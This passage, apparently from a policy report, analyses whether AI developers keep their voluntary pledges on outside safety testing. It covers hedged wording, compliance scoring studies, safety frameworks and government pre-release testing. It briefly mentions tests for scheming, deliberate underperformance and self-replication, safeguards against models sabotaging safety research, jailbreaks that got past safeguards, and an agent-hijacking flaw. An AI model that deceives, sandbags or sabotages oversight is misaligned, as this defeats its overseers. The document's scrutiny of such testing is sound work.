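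A single sentence can also contain several hedges. At Seoul, companies agreed that risk assessments "should" (not "will") "consider" (not "act on") the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Any one of these three hedges would be enough to let a company disregard an evaluator.

### Counting hedges in the Forum's report

The Frontier Model Forum's 17-page report on third-party assessment is long enough for a useful count. The count below includes every use of each exact word in the executive summary and body, but not related forms such as "appropriately".

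| Word | Uses | What the word applies to |
|---|---|---|
| may | Just under 40 | 5 describe what developers do, and 7 the access, documents or depth an assessment needs |
| might | 19 | Mostly what attackers, assessors or tests could do |
| appropriate | 18 | 6 concern access, and 5 whether outside assessment suits the situation at all |
| must | 5 | 3 concern assessors, 1 documentation and 1 the scope of testing |
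| should | 2 | 1 concerns assessors and 1 how their work with developers evolves |
| shall | 0 | – |

The total of about 75 for the first three words overstates the hedging, because many uses describe ordinary uncertainty, such as what techniques an attacker might try, and the executive summary repeats some of the body. The report's use of "must" and "should" is more revealing, since neither word ever has the developer as its subject. The Frontier Model Forum writes that assessors must maintain their independence, have the right experience and show that they can handle privileged access responsibly, but not that developers must or should give them that access.

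Counting the uses of "may" doesn't show why a writer chose the word. A careful scientist and a company that wants to keep its options open would both write "may", and a report that describes varied practices will use it often. The count also leaves out firm verbs such as "require", which the Forum uses for documents. And a company could avoid "may" throughout a policy without committing to anything.

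### Minimum compliant conduct

A better test of a pledge is the least a company could do without breaking its literal wording. Readers can work this out by identifying the least demanding action that would satisfy each phrase and combining the results. This minimum is what the pledge would still require of a company that had lost interest in outside testing. It doesn't predict how companies will behave, since most do a good deal more.

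For a company about to release a model, paragraph I of the Seoul commitments works out as follows:

1. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced. A company with a slightly weaker model can stop here.
2. The company "will" assess risks across the model's life, including before deployment. This part is firm, so the company needs at least one assessment before release and some kind of check afterwards. Its own staff can do both.
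3. It assesses risks before and during training "as appropriate". It can decide that neither is appropriate.
4. The assessment should cover the model's capabilities, the context of its use and how well the safeguards work. The text sets no standard of depth, so a few paragraphs on each would do.
5. The assessment should consider internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". If the company has commissioned no external evaluation, it may have no external results to consider.

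At minimum, a company therefore needs only a short internal assessment before release and a brief check later, with no outsider involved. Because the companies separately affirmed external red teaming, complying with the whole Seoul text would also require at least one outside red teamer, though the company could ignore that person's findings, subject to the weak duty in step 5.

The 2023 red-teaming commitment requires more. In the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), the companies promise a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for major public releases within scope. The commitment requires nothing for models outside that scope.

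The regime must include external red teaming and draw on "independent domain experts". The plural suggests at least two people. The text doesn't define "independent" or set a length for the tests, so two paid contractors would qualify, and each could work for a day. The company must give "significant attention" to the five listed subjects when it designs the regime, but its own staff can test whatever the contractors don't. It must also publish its red-teaming procedures, which might take a page of the system card.

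At a minimum, a company could meet the pledge with an internal exercise on five subjects, two days of outside work and a published description. If METR's six people at Anthropic spent a full year red teaming its models, they would do more than 600 times as much outside work, and the pledge's wording would cover both arrangements.

To score companies for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to write their own criteria, because the commitments did not specify how to decide whether a company had done enough. The vague wording still caused some disagreement between scorers. The paper recommends that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it.

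This literal reading is harsh, since concern for its reputation probably keeps a large developer well above the minimum. A company that gave two contractors a day each to test its model would look ridiculous if the details came out. But that pressure depends on disclosure, and the company could truthfully report that independent experts had red-teamed its model without giving those details.

### A two-day test

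In a harder case, between the minimum and good practice, a company gives one contractor, a microbiologist, two days with a nearly finished model. She reports that the model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, but the company ignores her report and releases it. The table assumes that the model is in scope, that the company has signed or written each text, and that no exemption applies.

| Text | Has the company broken it? |
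|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Perhaps, if she was the only outside expert or the public report omits her results |
| Seoul, 2024 | Probably, if nobody read her report; probably not, if someone read it and set it aside |
| Frontier Model Forum report, 2025 | No, because it prescribes nothing |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Probably not |
| White House accord, 2026 | Not by ignoring her, unless she was also the company's auditor |
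| EU Code of Practice | Probably, because two days is far below its benchmark of 20 business days |

Whether a company has breached the Seoul pledge depends on whether anyone there read the report, which outsiders can't see. Leaving it unopened looks like a breach, because someone presumably has to know what is in a report to decide that it is not "appropriate" to consider. If a manager reads it and writes "not relevant to the final version", the company has a defence, though the public consequences are the same.

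Under the 2023 text, the company's public report should include the results of adversarial testing used to judge whether the model is fit for release. Leaving out the microbiologist's findings would therefore be a more serious problem than giving her only two days. The company could try to rely on the exception for dangerous capabilities, but that exception is attached to safety evaluations, which the text lists separately from adversarial results.

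Testing an unfinished model also helps the company. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 on early tests by ARC, the organisation METR grew out of. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own further training of the model, before "a reliable judgment" of the risks was possible. A developer can cite the same limitation to dismiss an unwelcome finding, even if it chose which version to supply.

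### The argument for hedging

The best argument for discretionary wording is that the science of testing is young, qualified assessors are few, different models need different tests, and firm promises create legal risk. These points are all at least partly true, but they are much better reasons for a general pledge that leaves room for judgement than for a pledge nobody can check.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the science of AI evaluation "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Methods also change quickly. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a draft of the EU Code that would have had companies commit a set percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment. It argued that this could lock in current approaches and discourage better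 ones, which is a fair objection to prescribing a method.

The limits of evaluation science are a weak reason not to promise that an outsider will test the model or that the company will respond to the results. AISI still regards independent evaluations as a critical incentive for companies to improve safety. Some firm promises need no advanced science, such as letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to this.

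Their scores also suggest where immature science is a good excuse. For each part of a framework, the researchers combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion. The combined score for risk analysis was only 39%, while the median company scored 17%. For governance, which includes audits and oversight, the combined score was 75% and the median was 20%. The researchers suggest that good methods for analysing risk may not exist yet, while good governance practices exist but companies haven't adopted them. The combined score might exaggerate what one company could manage, because some of the best promises come from companies behind the frontier, which may face less pressure to carry them out.

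There are few qualified assessors, so a developer that promised a month of outside testing for every model might be unable to find the testers. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* lists factors that would affect how much of this work METR could do, including whether it could hire the people it needed without neglecting its research and whether companies would give it access. Developers control access, so the shortage is not entirely outside their influence.

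A shortage of evaluators justifies making a promise of external testing conditional on finding one. The company could still make the condition checkable by disclosing whom it asked, when it asked and why they declined. OpenAI's condition that testers be available doesn't require this disclosure. The shortage doesn't justify ignoring a report from an evaluator the company did find. Firm promises might even ease the shortage, since an evaluation organisation can hire more confidently if it knows how much work is coming.

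A minor model update may not need the same scrutiny as a new flagship model. The position paper called for the EU Code to recognise a variety of outside assessments after release, including bug bounties. It also criticised the Code's requirements for evaluators' time, computing budgets and access as going far beyond current norms.

Variety can be written into a promise, though. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to give content to the EU Code's term "appropriate":

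- AL1: prompts and answers only, with minimal information about the model. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- AL2: limited access to the model's workings, with substantial information. This might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- AL3: full access to the model's workings, with comprehensive information. This might suit a step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the test.

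A company that adopted such a schedule would still classify its own models, but outsiders could challenge the classification. The schedule would also need to account for gains spread over several updates. If a ten-point gain on some benchmark triggered AL2, a company could release three updates of four points each without triggering it. Measuring the gain from the last model tested at AL2 would prevent this.

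Wang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to companies. They find that some of the 2023 commitments were a poor fit for some signatories, and recommend tailoring commitments to individual companies or to their role in the supply chain. Commitments could then be firm without requiring a company that mostly builds on other developers' models to do work meant for those developers.

Firm promises create legal risk, which became more important when California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but note that it is legally unclear what counts as one. A company that writes "will" in its framework now takes a risk that it could avoid by writing "may".

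The first public dispute came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the group said this rating triggered protections against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

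OpenAI denied any violation. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models with both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model lacked that autonomy but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

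The unclear wording gave OpenAI a defence but also gave the watchdog grounds for its accusation. If the framework had spelled out both conditions before the launch, OpenAI would have had a stronger answer, and outsiders could have debated the real issue of whether the model had long-range autonomy. A company worried about liability can make a smaller promise in clearer terms, such as one outside evaluator and ten working days for every model in its "high" category. It would then know exactly how to comply, and according to the Midas Project's founder, SB 53 lets companies change their plans as needed.

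If a company avoids firm wording because someone might hold it legally to its promise, the public has little reason to rely on that promise.

Firmer wording has drawbacks that the four premises leave out. Fewer companies might sign, and some that now do more than they promised might cut back to the new minimum. These effects are hard to estimate, but both are reasons to keep the firm part of a pledge modest.

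Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments could have included one more sentence, committing each company, before each release, either to have an independent evaluator test the model or to publish its reasons for not doing so. A company could still skip testing for a minor update, or because no qualified evaluator was available, and it could comply just by publishing that explanation, which takes almost no effort. But a developer that released its most capable model without an outside test would have to admit it, and critics could compare its reasons with what its competitors had managed.

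## Scoring companies against the White House commitments

The wording of the 2023 White House commitments makes it hard to tell whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories' compliance using public evidence up to 31 December 2024. They credited eight companies with external red teaming, four of them only for taking part in one public event. Other companies reported using outside testers but received no credit because they had published too little about the work. The scores therefore reflect what companies disclosed better than what they did.

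### How the scoring worked

The 16 companies are the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording and scored each company on every indicator, making 480 decisions in total. A company scores 1 on an indicator if public documents show that it fulfilled that part of the commitments, and 0 otherwise.

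The researchers looked for evidence in each company's main publications, such as model cards, safety policies and blog posts, and used the AI search engine Perplexity to search for more. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored every item, giving a source and a quotation each time, and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest.

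The paper calls this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. About half the final scores are 1s, so two people scoring at random in those proportions would agree about half the time. The actual rate is roughly midway between that and perfect agreement. The researchers also refined their criteria as disagreements came up. This was hard to avoid with such vague commitments, but another careful team might have settled on different criteria.

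The researchers scored model-specific indicators on each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. This fits the scope of the September 2023 text, but the July text could exempt some of these flagships, so some zeros may be for promises that didn't apply to the model. The researchers scored Palantir, which mostly doesn't build models, on its software platform.

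### Results that bear on external testing

| Indicator | What a company had to show | Companies credited |
|---|---|---|
| External red teaming | A structured exercise devoted to it, with a description of what the outsiders did | 8: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Coverage of risks | Red teaming on every subject the commitment names | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |
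| New bounty, contest or prize | A scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in the flagship | 4: Anthropic, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| AI in an existing bug bounty | An existing scheme that now includes AI systems | 7: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Results of adversarial testing | Published results of the tests used to judge fitness for release | 5: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
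| Sharing with government | A lasting arrangement to share non-public information about risks | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |

The last row also involves testing. Anthropic and OpenAI got that point for agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine their models directly.

Only two companies showed that their red teaming covered every risk the commitment names. Google did not get the point because the researchers found nothing on how its models behave when connected to tools and other systems. Amazon and Meta lacked evidence on both this and self-replication. The researchers may have been easier on Anthropic. In explaining why it got the point, they mention national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use, which was the reason Google did not get it.

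The two bounty rows make up the commitment on third-party reporting. Companies averaged 34.4% on this commitment, and eight scored zero: Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty but did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems.

The average makes the other companies look worse than they should. The commitment lets a company either set up a bounty or add its AI systems to an existing one, but the study scores the two options separately. Google did the second and got 50%, even though that was all the commitment required. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies complied, which is half rather than a third.

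### How Cohere got its point

Cohere, a Canadian developer that signed in September 2023, shows how little the external red-teaming indicator can require. The researchers' criterion has four parts:

1. There must be a structured, organised exercise devoted to external red teaming. Cohere took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023.
2. There must be a description of the outside testers' role and activities. The source for Cohere is a page by Humane Intelligence, the evaluation group, and not anything Cohere wrote. This sits awkwardly with the study's rule that evidence should come from the companies themselves.
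3. The company must distinguish external from internal red teaming. A public event is clearly external, and the researchers found no evidence of internal red teaming at Cohere.
4. The exercise must be more than a bug bounty. The challenge was a separate event, so it passes.

Cohere therefore scores 1, although its flagship in the study, Command R+, is a 2024 model that nobody could have red-teamed at the 2023 event. The commitment covers red teaming of "all major public releases of new models within scope", but the criterion omits the word "all". Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got their points solely on the evidence of the same event.

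The event also explains why more companies got credit for external red teaming (eight) than for internal red teaming (seven), even though a company can usually test a model more easily with its own staff than with outsiders.

The next table applies stricter criteria to the evidence cited in the study.

| Criterion | Companies that would pass |
|---|---|
| The study's own | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
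| External red teaming beyond the one public event | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| External red teaming of the flagship model | Google, OpenAI; Meta unclear |
| Published results of external red teaming of the flagship | OpenAI |

Under the second criterion, Cohere's score for the whole red-teaming commitment would drop from 33% to zero, though its overall score would fall only from 43% to 40%. The average red-teaming score across all companies would fall from 35% to 27%.

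Anthropic fails the third criterion because the study's example, the company's work with biosecurity experts, dates from 2023, before the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that counts as its flagship. But the study also credits Anthropic with giving the US AI Safety Institute its new models before release, and a fair scorer would probably count that as external testing of the flagship.

I think the second criterion is the most reasonable for the data available. The third is closer to what the companies promised, but the researchers didn't collect evidence with it in mind, so some companies might fail it only because nobody looked for the right document.

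### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. It doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the eight companies with a zero for external red teaming had in fact reported some work with outsiders:

- IBM hired another company to red-team its Granite models but did not explain how the testing worked.
- Salesforce reported two external exercises, without enough detail to show how it had organised them.
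- Inflection mentioned commissioning outside experts and gave no further information.
- Apple described red-teaming projects with both internal and external participants, which the researchers did not consider a detailed regime.
- Adobe worked with outside security researchers, partly through a bug bounty, which doesn't count.
- Microsoft reported building up external red-teaming capacity but left it unclear whether outsiders had tested its models.

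IBM may well have had more outside testing than Cohere, which got the point.

Amazon's zero for external red teaming is probably a mistake, or at least inconsistent. The study records no relevant evidence in that category, but under adversarial testing it records that Amazon reported using external red teaming on its Nova models without publishing the results. The Brennan Center (2025) has published an email in which Amazon describes its red teaming as in line with the voluntary commitments and mentions "extensive in-house testing" of Nova. The email supports Amazon's point for internal red teaming. It would not settle the score for external red teaming, because the researchers wanted details to back up this kind of assurance from a company.

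Only Palantir's zero came with no sign of any outside testing, and Palantir had little reason to do any.

Readers can't tell from the number of companies with a point how many used outside testers. If 12 of the 16 companies used them and eight of those described the work well enough to get credit, the study would record eight points. It would also record eight if only eight companies had used outside testers and all of them had described the work well enough. Public documents can't distinguish these cases because they don't show how often companies use outside testers without publishing the details.

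Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might have kept a commitment without publishing evidence of it. They still defend relying on disclosure because the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. Using only company documents also gives each company control over its own score. The method is a fair way to encourage disclosure, but a company can raise its score by describing a single exercise more fully, without doing any more testing.

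A score of 1 has limits too, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. There are also only two possible scores, so OpenAI gets the same point for its standing network of paid experts as Stability AI gets for joining one event.

The companies promised to publish under the commitment on public reporting, so it is much harder to argue there that missing information proves nothing. Their reports were supposed to include the results of adversarial testing used to judge whether a model was fit for release. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta all described some of their testing but left out those results. Google's technical report on Gemini mentions three kinds of external testing but gives no findings from any of them. If these models were in scope, this is the best evidence in the study that companies broke a promise about testing.

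### The overall scores

Companies averaged 53.3% across all 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the evidence cut-off.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. All six members got two points for sharing information through the Forum, but leaving out those two indicators only narrows the gap from about 34 percentage points to about 30. The members are mostly large companies that build the most capable models, and they have more to report and more staff to write the reports, so the scores can't show that belonging to the Forum made a company behave better.

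The overall average also includes many points that companies got without doing anything. Eight companies had no audio or image models, so they received full marks on all four indicators for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content. Those marks make up 32 of the roughly 256 points awarded. Without the watermarking commitment, the average falls to about 47%. The separate indicators are more informative about external testing than the totals are. IBM, for example, scored 53.3% overall but zero for red teaming.

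Some figures differ between the paper's abstract and its body, including the average score for protecting model weights, which is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. This gap would result if Palantir scored zero in one calculation and, because it doesn't develop frontier models, got full marks by default in the other. Giving Palantir full marks instead of zero also raises its total from 37% to 47%.

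The overall average also varies between versions. The abstract of the long version rounds it to 53%, Wang and colleagues give 54% in the abstract of the conference version, and a listing of the same paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has 52%. These differences are small and don't change the results on external testing, but they are a reason not to read much into a gap of a few points between two companies.

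### The press reviews of 2024

Journalists had already examined the commitments on their first anniversary, in July 2024. *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, a summary of the magazine's article, companies were doing more red teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear whether they would have done so without the commitments. Wang and colleagues note that the magazine found less evidence of progress on third-party reporting and public reports. This broadly agrees with their own results, although they found plenty of reports on what models can do.

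Biden administration officials were happy with the progress in the first year, MLex reported. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw some good practices but thought the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, told the publication that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties that satisfied the text but excluded important safety problems such as jailbreaks. Microsoft still got full marks for third-party reporting in the later study. Both assessments can be right, because the study's criterion was whether a bounty covers AI systems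 in some way, while Stein-Perlman considered whether it covers the flaws that matter most.

The two accounts of OpenAI are harder to reconcile. Stein-Perlman said OpenAI's bug bounty excluded issues with its models. The study gives OpenAI both bounty points, on the grounds that it had expanded the programme to include model issues. A later rule change doesn't explain the disagreement, because the study's source is from 2023 and Transformer published its review in 2024. Either one account is wrong about the programme or the two use different definitions of a model issue. If Stein-Perlman was right, OpenAI's full marks for third-party reporting are too generous.

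Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, and the study also found no evidence of such tests. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company doesn't test for this specifically but does assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. This is only a partial answer, because a model that can't break into a computer may be less likely to spread on its own, but one that already has access to its own files and a rented server wouldn't need to break in. Still, the companies committed only to giving "significant attention" to self-replication when designing their red teaming, so Meta could argue that it had complied.

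Journalists can add to a study of documents by questioning companies directly. When asked, Meta admitted that it hadn't run a particular test, whereas the researchers could record only that they had found no evidence of one. But companies choose what to tell journalists, and readers usually can't check the answers. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even when companies claimed comprehensive red teaming, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the companies had tested for.

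Press reports can also include evidence from people the company hasn't authorised to speak. A whistleblower told *The Washington Post* that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues would have excluded this account because their scoring system relies on company publications. It is one person's account and concerns internal tests, but it describes how OpenAI tested a model, while the documents they used mostly describe how companies say they test.

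### No rescoring since 2024

Wang and colleagues released their paper in August 2025 and revised it that September, but its evidence stops at the end of 2024. No one seems to have rescored the 16 companies with the same rubric since. The scores therefore don't cover the models or testing arrangements of 2025 and 2026, such as METR's access at Anthropic.

The nearest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which ranks companies on their safety practices more generally. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing", which is some evidence that it remained relatively open to outside testers. The index can't serve as an update on the 2023 promises, because it uses different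 criteria and includes companies that never made those promises, such as xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

Someone could repeat the original study with fairly little work, since the researchers published their search scripts and the sources they compiled. Anyone repeating it would first need to add a time limit to the external red-teaming criterion. Without one, Cohere could still get its point in 2026 for an event held in 2023.

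Better reporting by the companies would help more than another search. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, explaining what they did about each one and whether they changed anything as a result. They cite a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments next to the actions it has taken. Such a page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that the actions were adequate. For external testing, a useful entry would name the model and the testers, give the dates and the access they had, and link to their findings.

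## Whether the Seoul signatories published frameworks and had models tested

Under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Twelve of the 20 eventual signatories published one, nearly all by about that date. It is much harder to establish whether outsiders tested particular models before release. There are records of outside testing for recent flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 doesn't mention any outside testers.

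### Which companies published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories and what each has published. The table uses the December 2025 version of that list and takes rough timing from METR's earlier counts.

| Status | Original 16 signatories | Companies that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic |
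| Published by March 2025 | – | Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | – |
| No framework published | Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise required nothing new from them. Several others, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. METR earlier listed eleven frameworks and counted Nvidia among the companies still to publish. METR (2025) had added Nvidia's by March, bringing the total to twelve, and the total was the same when METR next updated its comparison of the frameworks.

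xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It said it would revise the draft within three months but took until August.

The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, graded the signatories on what their documents contained as well as whether they existed. On 19 February 2025, it announced that ten of the original 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled all parts of the promise. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

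The two trackers disagree about Meta and xAI. METR lists both as having published frameworks, while the Midas Project names both among the ten companies that fell short. On METR's list, six of the original 16 signatories had no framework for severe risks, and the Midas Project also gave six Fs. If these are the same six companies, which the announcement doesn't specify, then the other four that fell short had published frameworks that the Midas Project considered incomplete.

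### Documents that do not address severe risks

METR does not count IBM or Samsung among the companies with a framework. It notes that IBM described its existing AI governance but did not publish a framework for severe risks. Samsung did publish a safety framework, but for on-device AI, the smaller models that run on a phone or other appliance.

This treatment follows the Seoul text, in which signatories committed to publish a framework "focused on severe risks". A company could have excellent rules on privacy and bias and still have no plan for a model that helps someone make a weapon. Because the commitments concern frontier models, IBM and Samsung might argue that they build none and so had no severe risks to write about. They could have said so in a one-page framework, which would have met the deadline.

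METR warns that listing a document is not an endorsement of its substance, and the documents often have little substance. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. They also found some of the commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept them.

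### The record by December 2026

Two of the missing companies, Mistral and Z.ai (which METR lists as Zhipu AI), had still not published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung, the latest full record is METR's list of December 2025, and there is no sign that any of them has published one since.

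Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a safety framework, so it may have one that only regulators have seen. That would not satisfy its Seoul promise to publish one.

A company that has published a framework may not have fully carried it out. The Future of Life Institute records Anthropic and Meta as having implemented most of their policies and safeguards, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. These entries don't show whose models are safer, because Anthropic's comes from its own survey answer and a company with a modest framework can finish sooner than one with an ambitious framework.

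A company can also meet the deadline and later remove the most demanding part of its framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026, starting with the rewrite that dropped its pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned similar pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds makes no exception for competitors' actions. METR's list correctly records that all four companies published frameworks, but it doesn't show these changes.

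### Access for government institutes

The British and American governments set up institutes that could test models before release. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced an understanding on such tests. Five months later, in April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to unreleased models, with Google DeepMind the main exception.

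Anthropic and Meta gave Politico different explanations. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate body in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Anthropic quickly overcame Clark's logistical objection, and in June 2024 it gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

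On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under which it would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It would also advise on safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The announcement set no minimum testing time and did not commit either company to wait for the results.

The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both. The reports came out two to four weeks after the models went on sale, so early customers could not read them before buying. The tests still produced findings a company might not have volunteered, such as the American institute's finding that known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

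The work continued after the Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and expanded from models to the products built on them. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

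In 2026, CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber capabilities, and the British institute tested both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a CAISI test of Opus 4.7. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke its agreement, which was about access that CAISI could have decided not to use. Government testers also sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private, according to OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey.

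### The reports of shortened testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months previously. Some testers of o3, which was about to launch, had less than a week. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and one person who took part said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

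OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation is a fair answer for tests that OpenAI runs on every model, but a weaker one for outsiders, who may need to write a new test or work out why a model failed an old one. A few days after the report, METR published its evaluation of o3, which it said it had done in a relatively short time with only simple tools to help the model perform. METR added that more effort might well have drawn out greater ability.

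The Financial Times also reported a complaint that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model rather than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. A year later, OpenAI gave outside evaluators both early versions and the final launch candidates of GPT-5.5. This addresses most of the complaint if the evaluators had enough time with the launch candidates.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

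Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI had organised the letter.

The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model, with the dates of the tests. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK institute and other third parties.

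That reply would be true even if the outside tests happened in April, after the release. Google later told the Future of Life Institute that at least one evaluator had spent three to five weeks with a preview of the model. This is good evidence that outsiders tested it, but without dates it doesn't show whether they did so before 25 March.

The parliamentarians were right that the public learned too little too late. Proving a breach is harder, because the Seoul text sets no date for public reports and lets a company explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part. Google would have had a weak case for arguing that an experimental release is not a deployment, because anyone could use the model and a dangerous answer is just as useful to an attacker when the model is labelled experimental.

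### Who tested five recent flagship models

The next table draws on system cards and company survey answers collected by the Future of Life Institute. The first four models came out in the first half of 2026. The xAI entry covers Grok 4.1, whose model card dates from November 2025. It is unclear whether outsiders tested xAI's later models before release.

| Model | Outsiders and what they examined | Timing | What became public |
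|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research (scheming, deliberate underperformance); SecureBio (biology); Irregular (cyber); CAISI (biology, cyber); UK institute (cyber); unnamed red teamers (cyber) | Before release, but after broad use inside OpenAI; longest access two to three weeks | Excerpts and summaries in the system card, with OpenAI having the final say |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK institute (cyber; behaviour relevant to misalignment) | Before release; dates and length not stated | Anthropic's summary of the key findings |
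| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis (weapons, cyber, loss of control, manipulation) | Before release; longest access two to three weeks | Google's high-level summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI (harmful requests); Handshake AI (jailbreaks); Apollo Research (deception, loss of control); Irregular (cyber); Deloitte, Faculty, SecureBio and Frontier Design (help with biological testing) | Before broad use inside Meta; length not stated | Apollo's findings in summary; others' right to publish not stated |
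| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing about outside tests |

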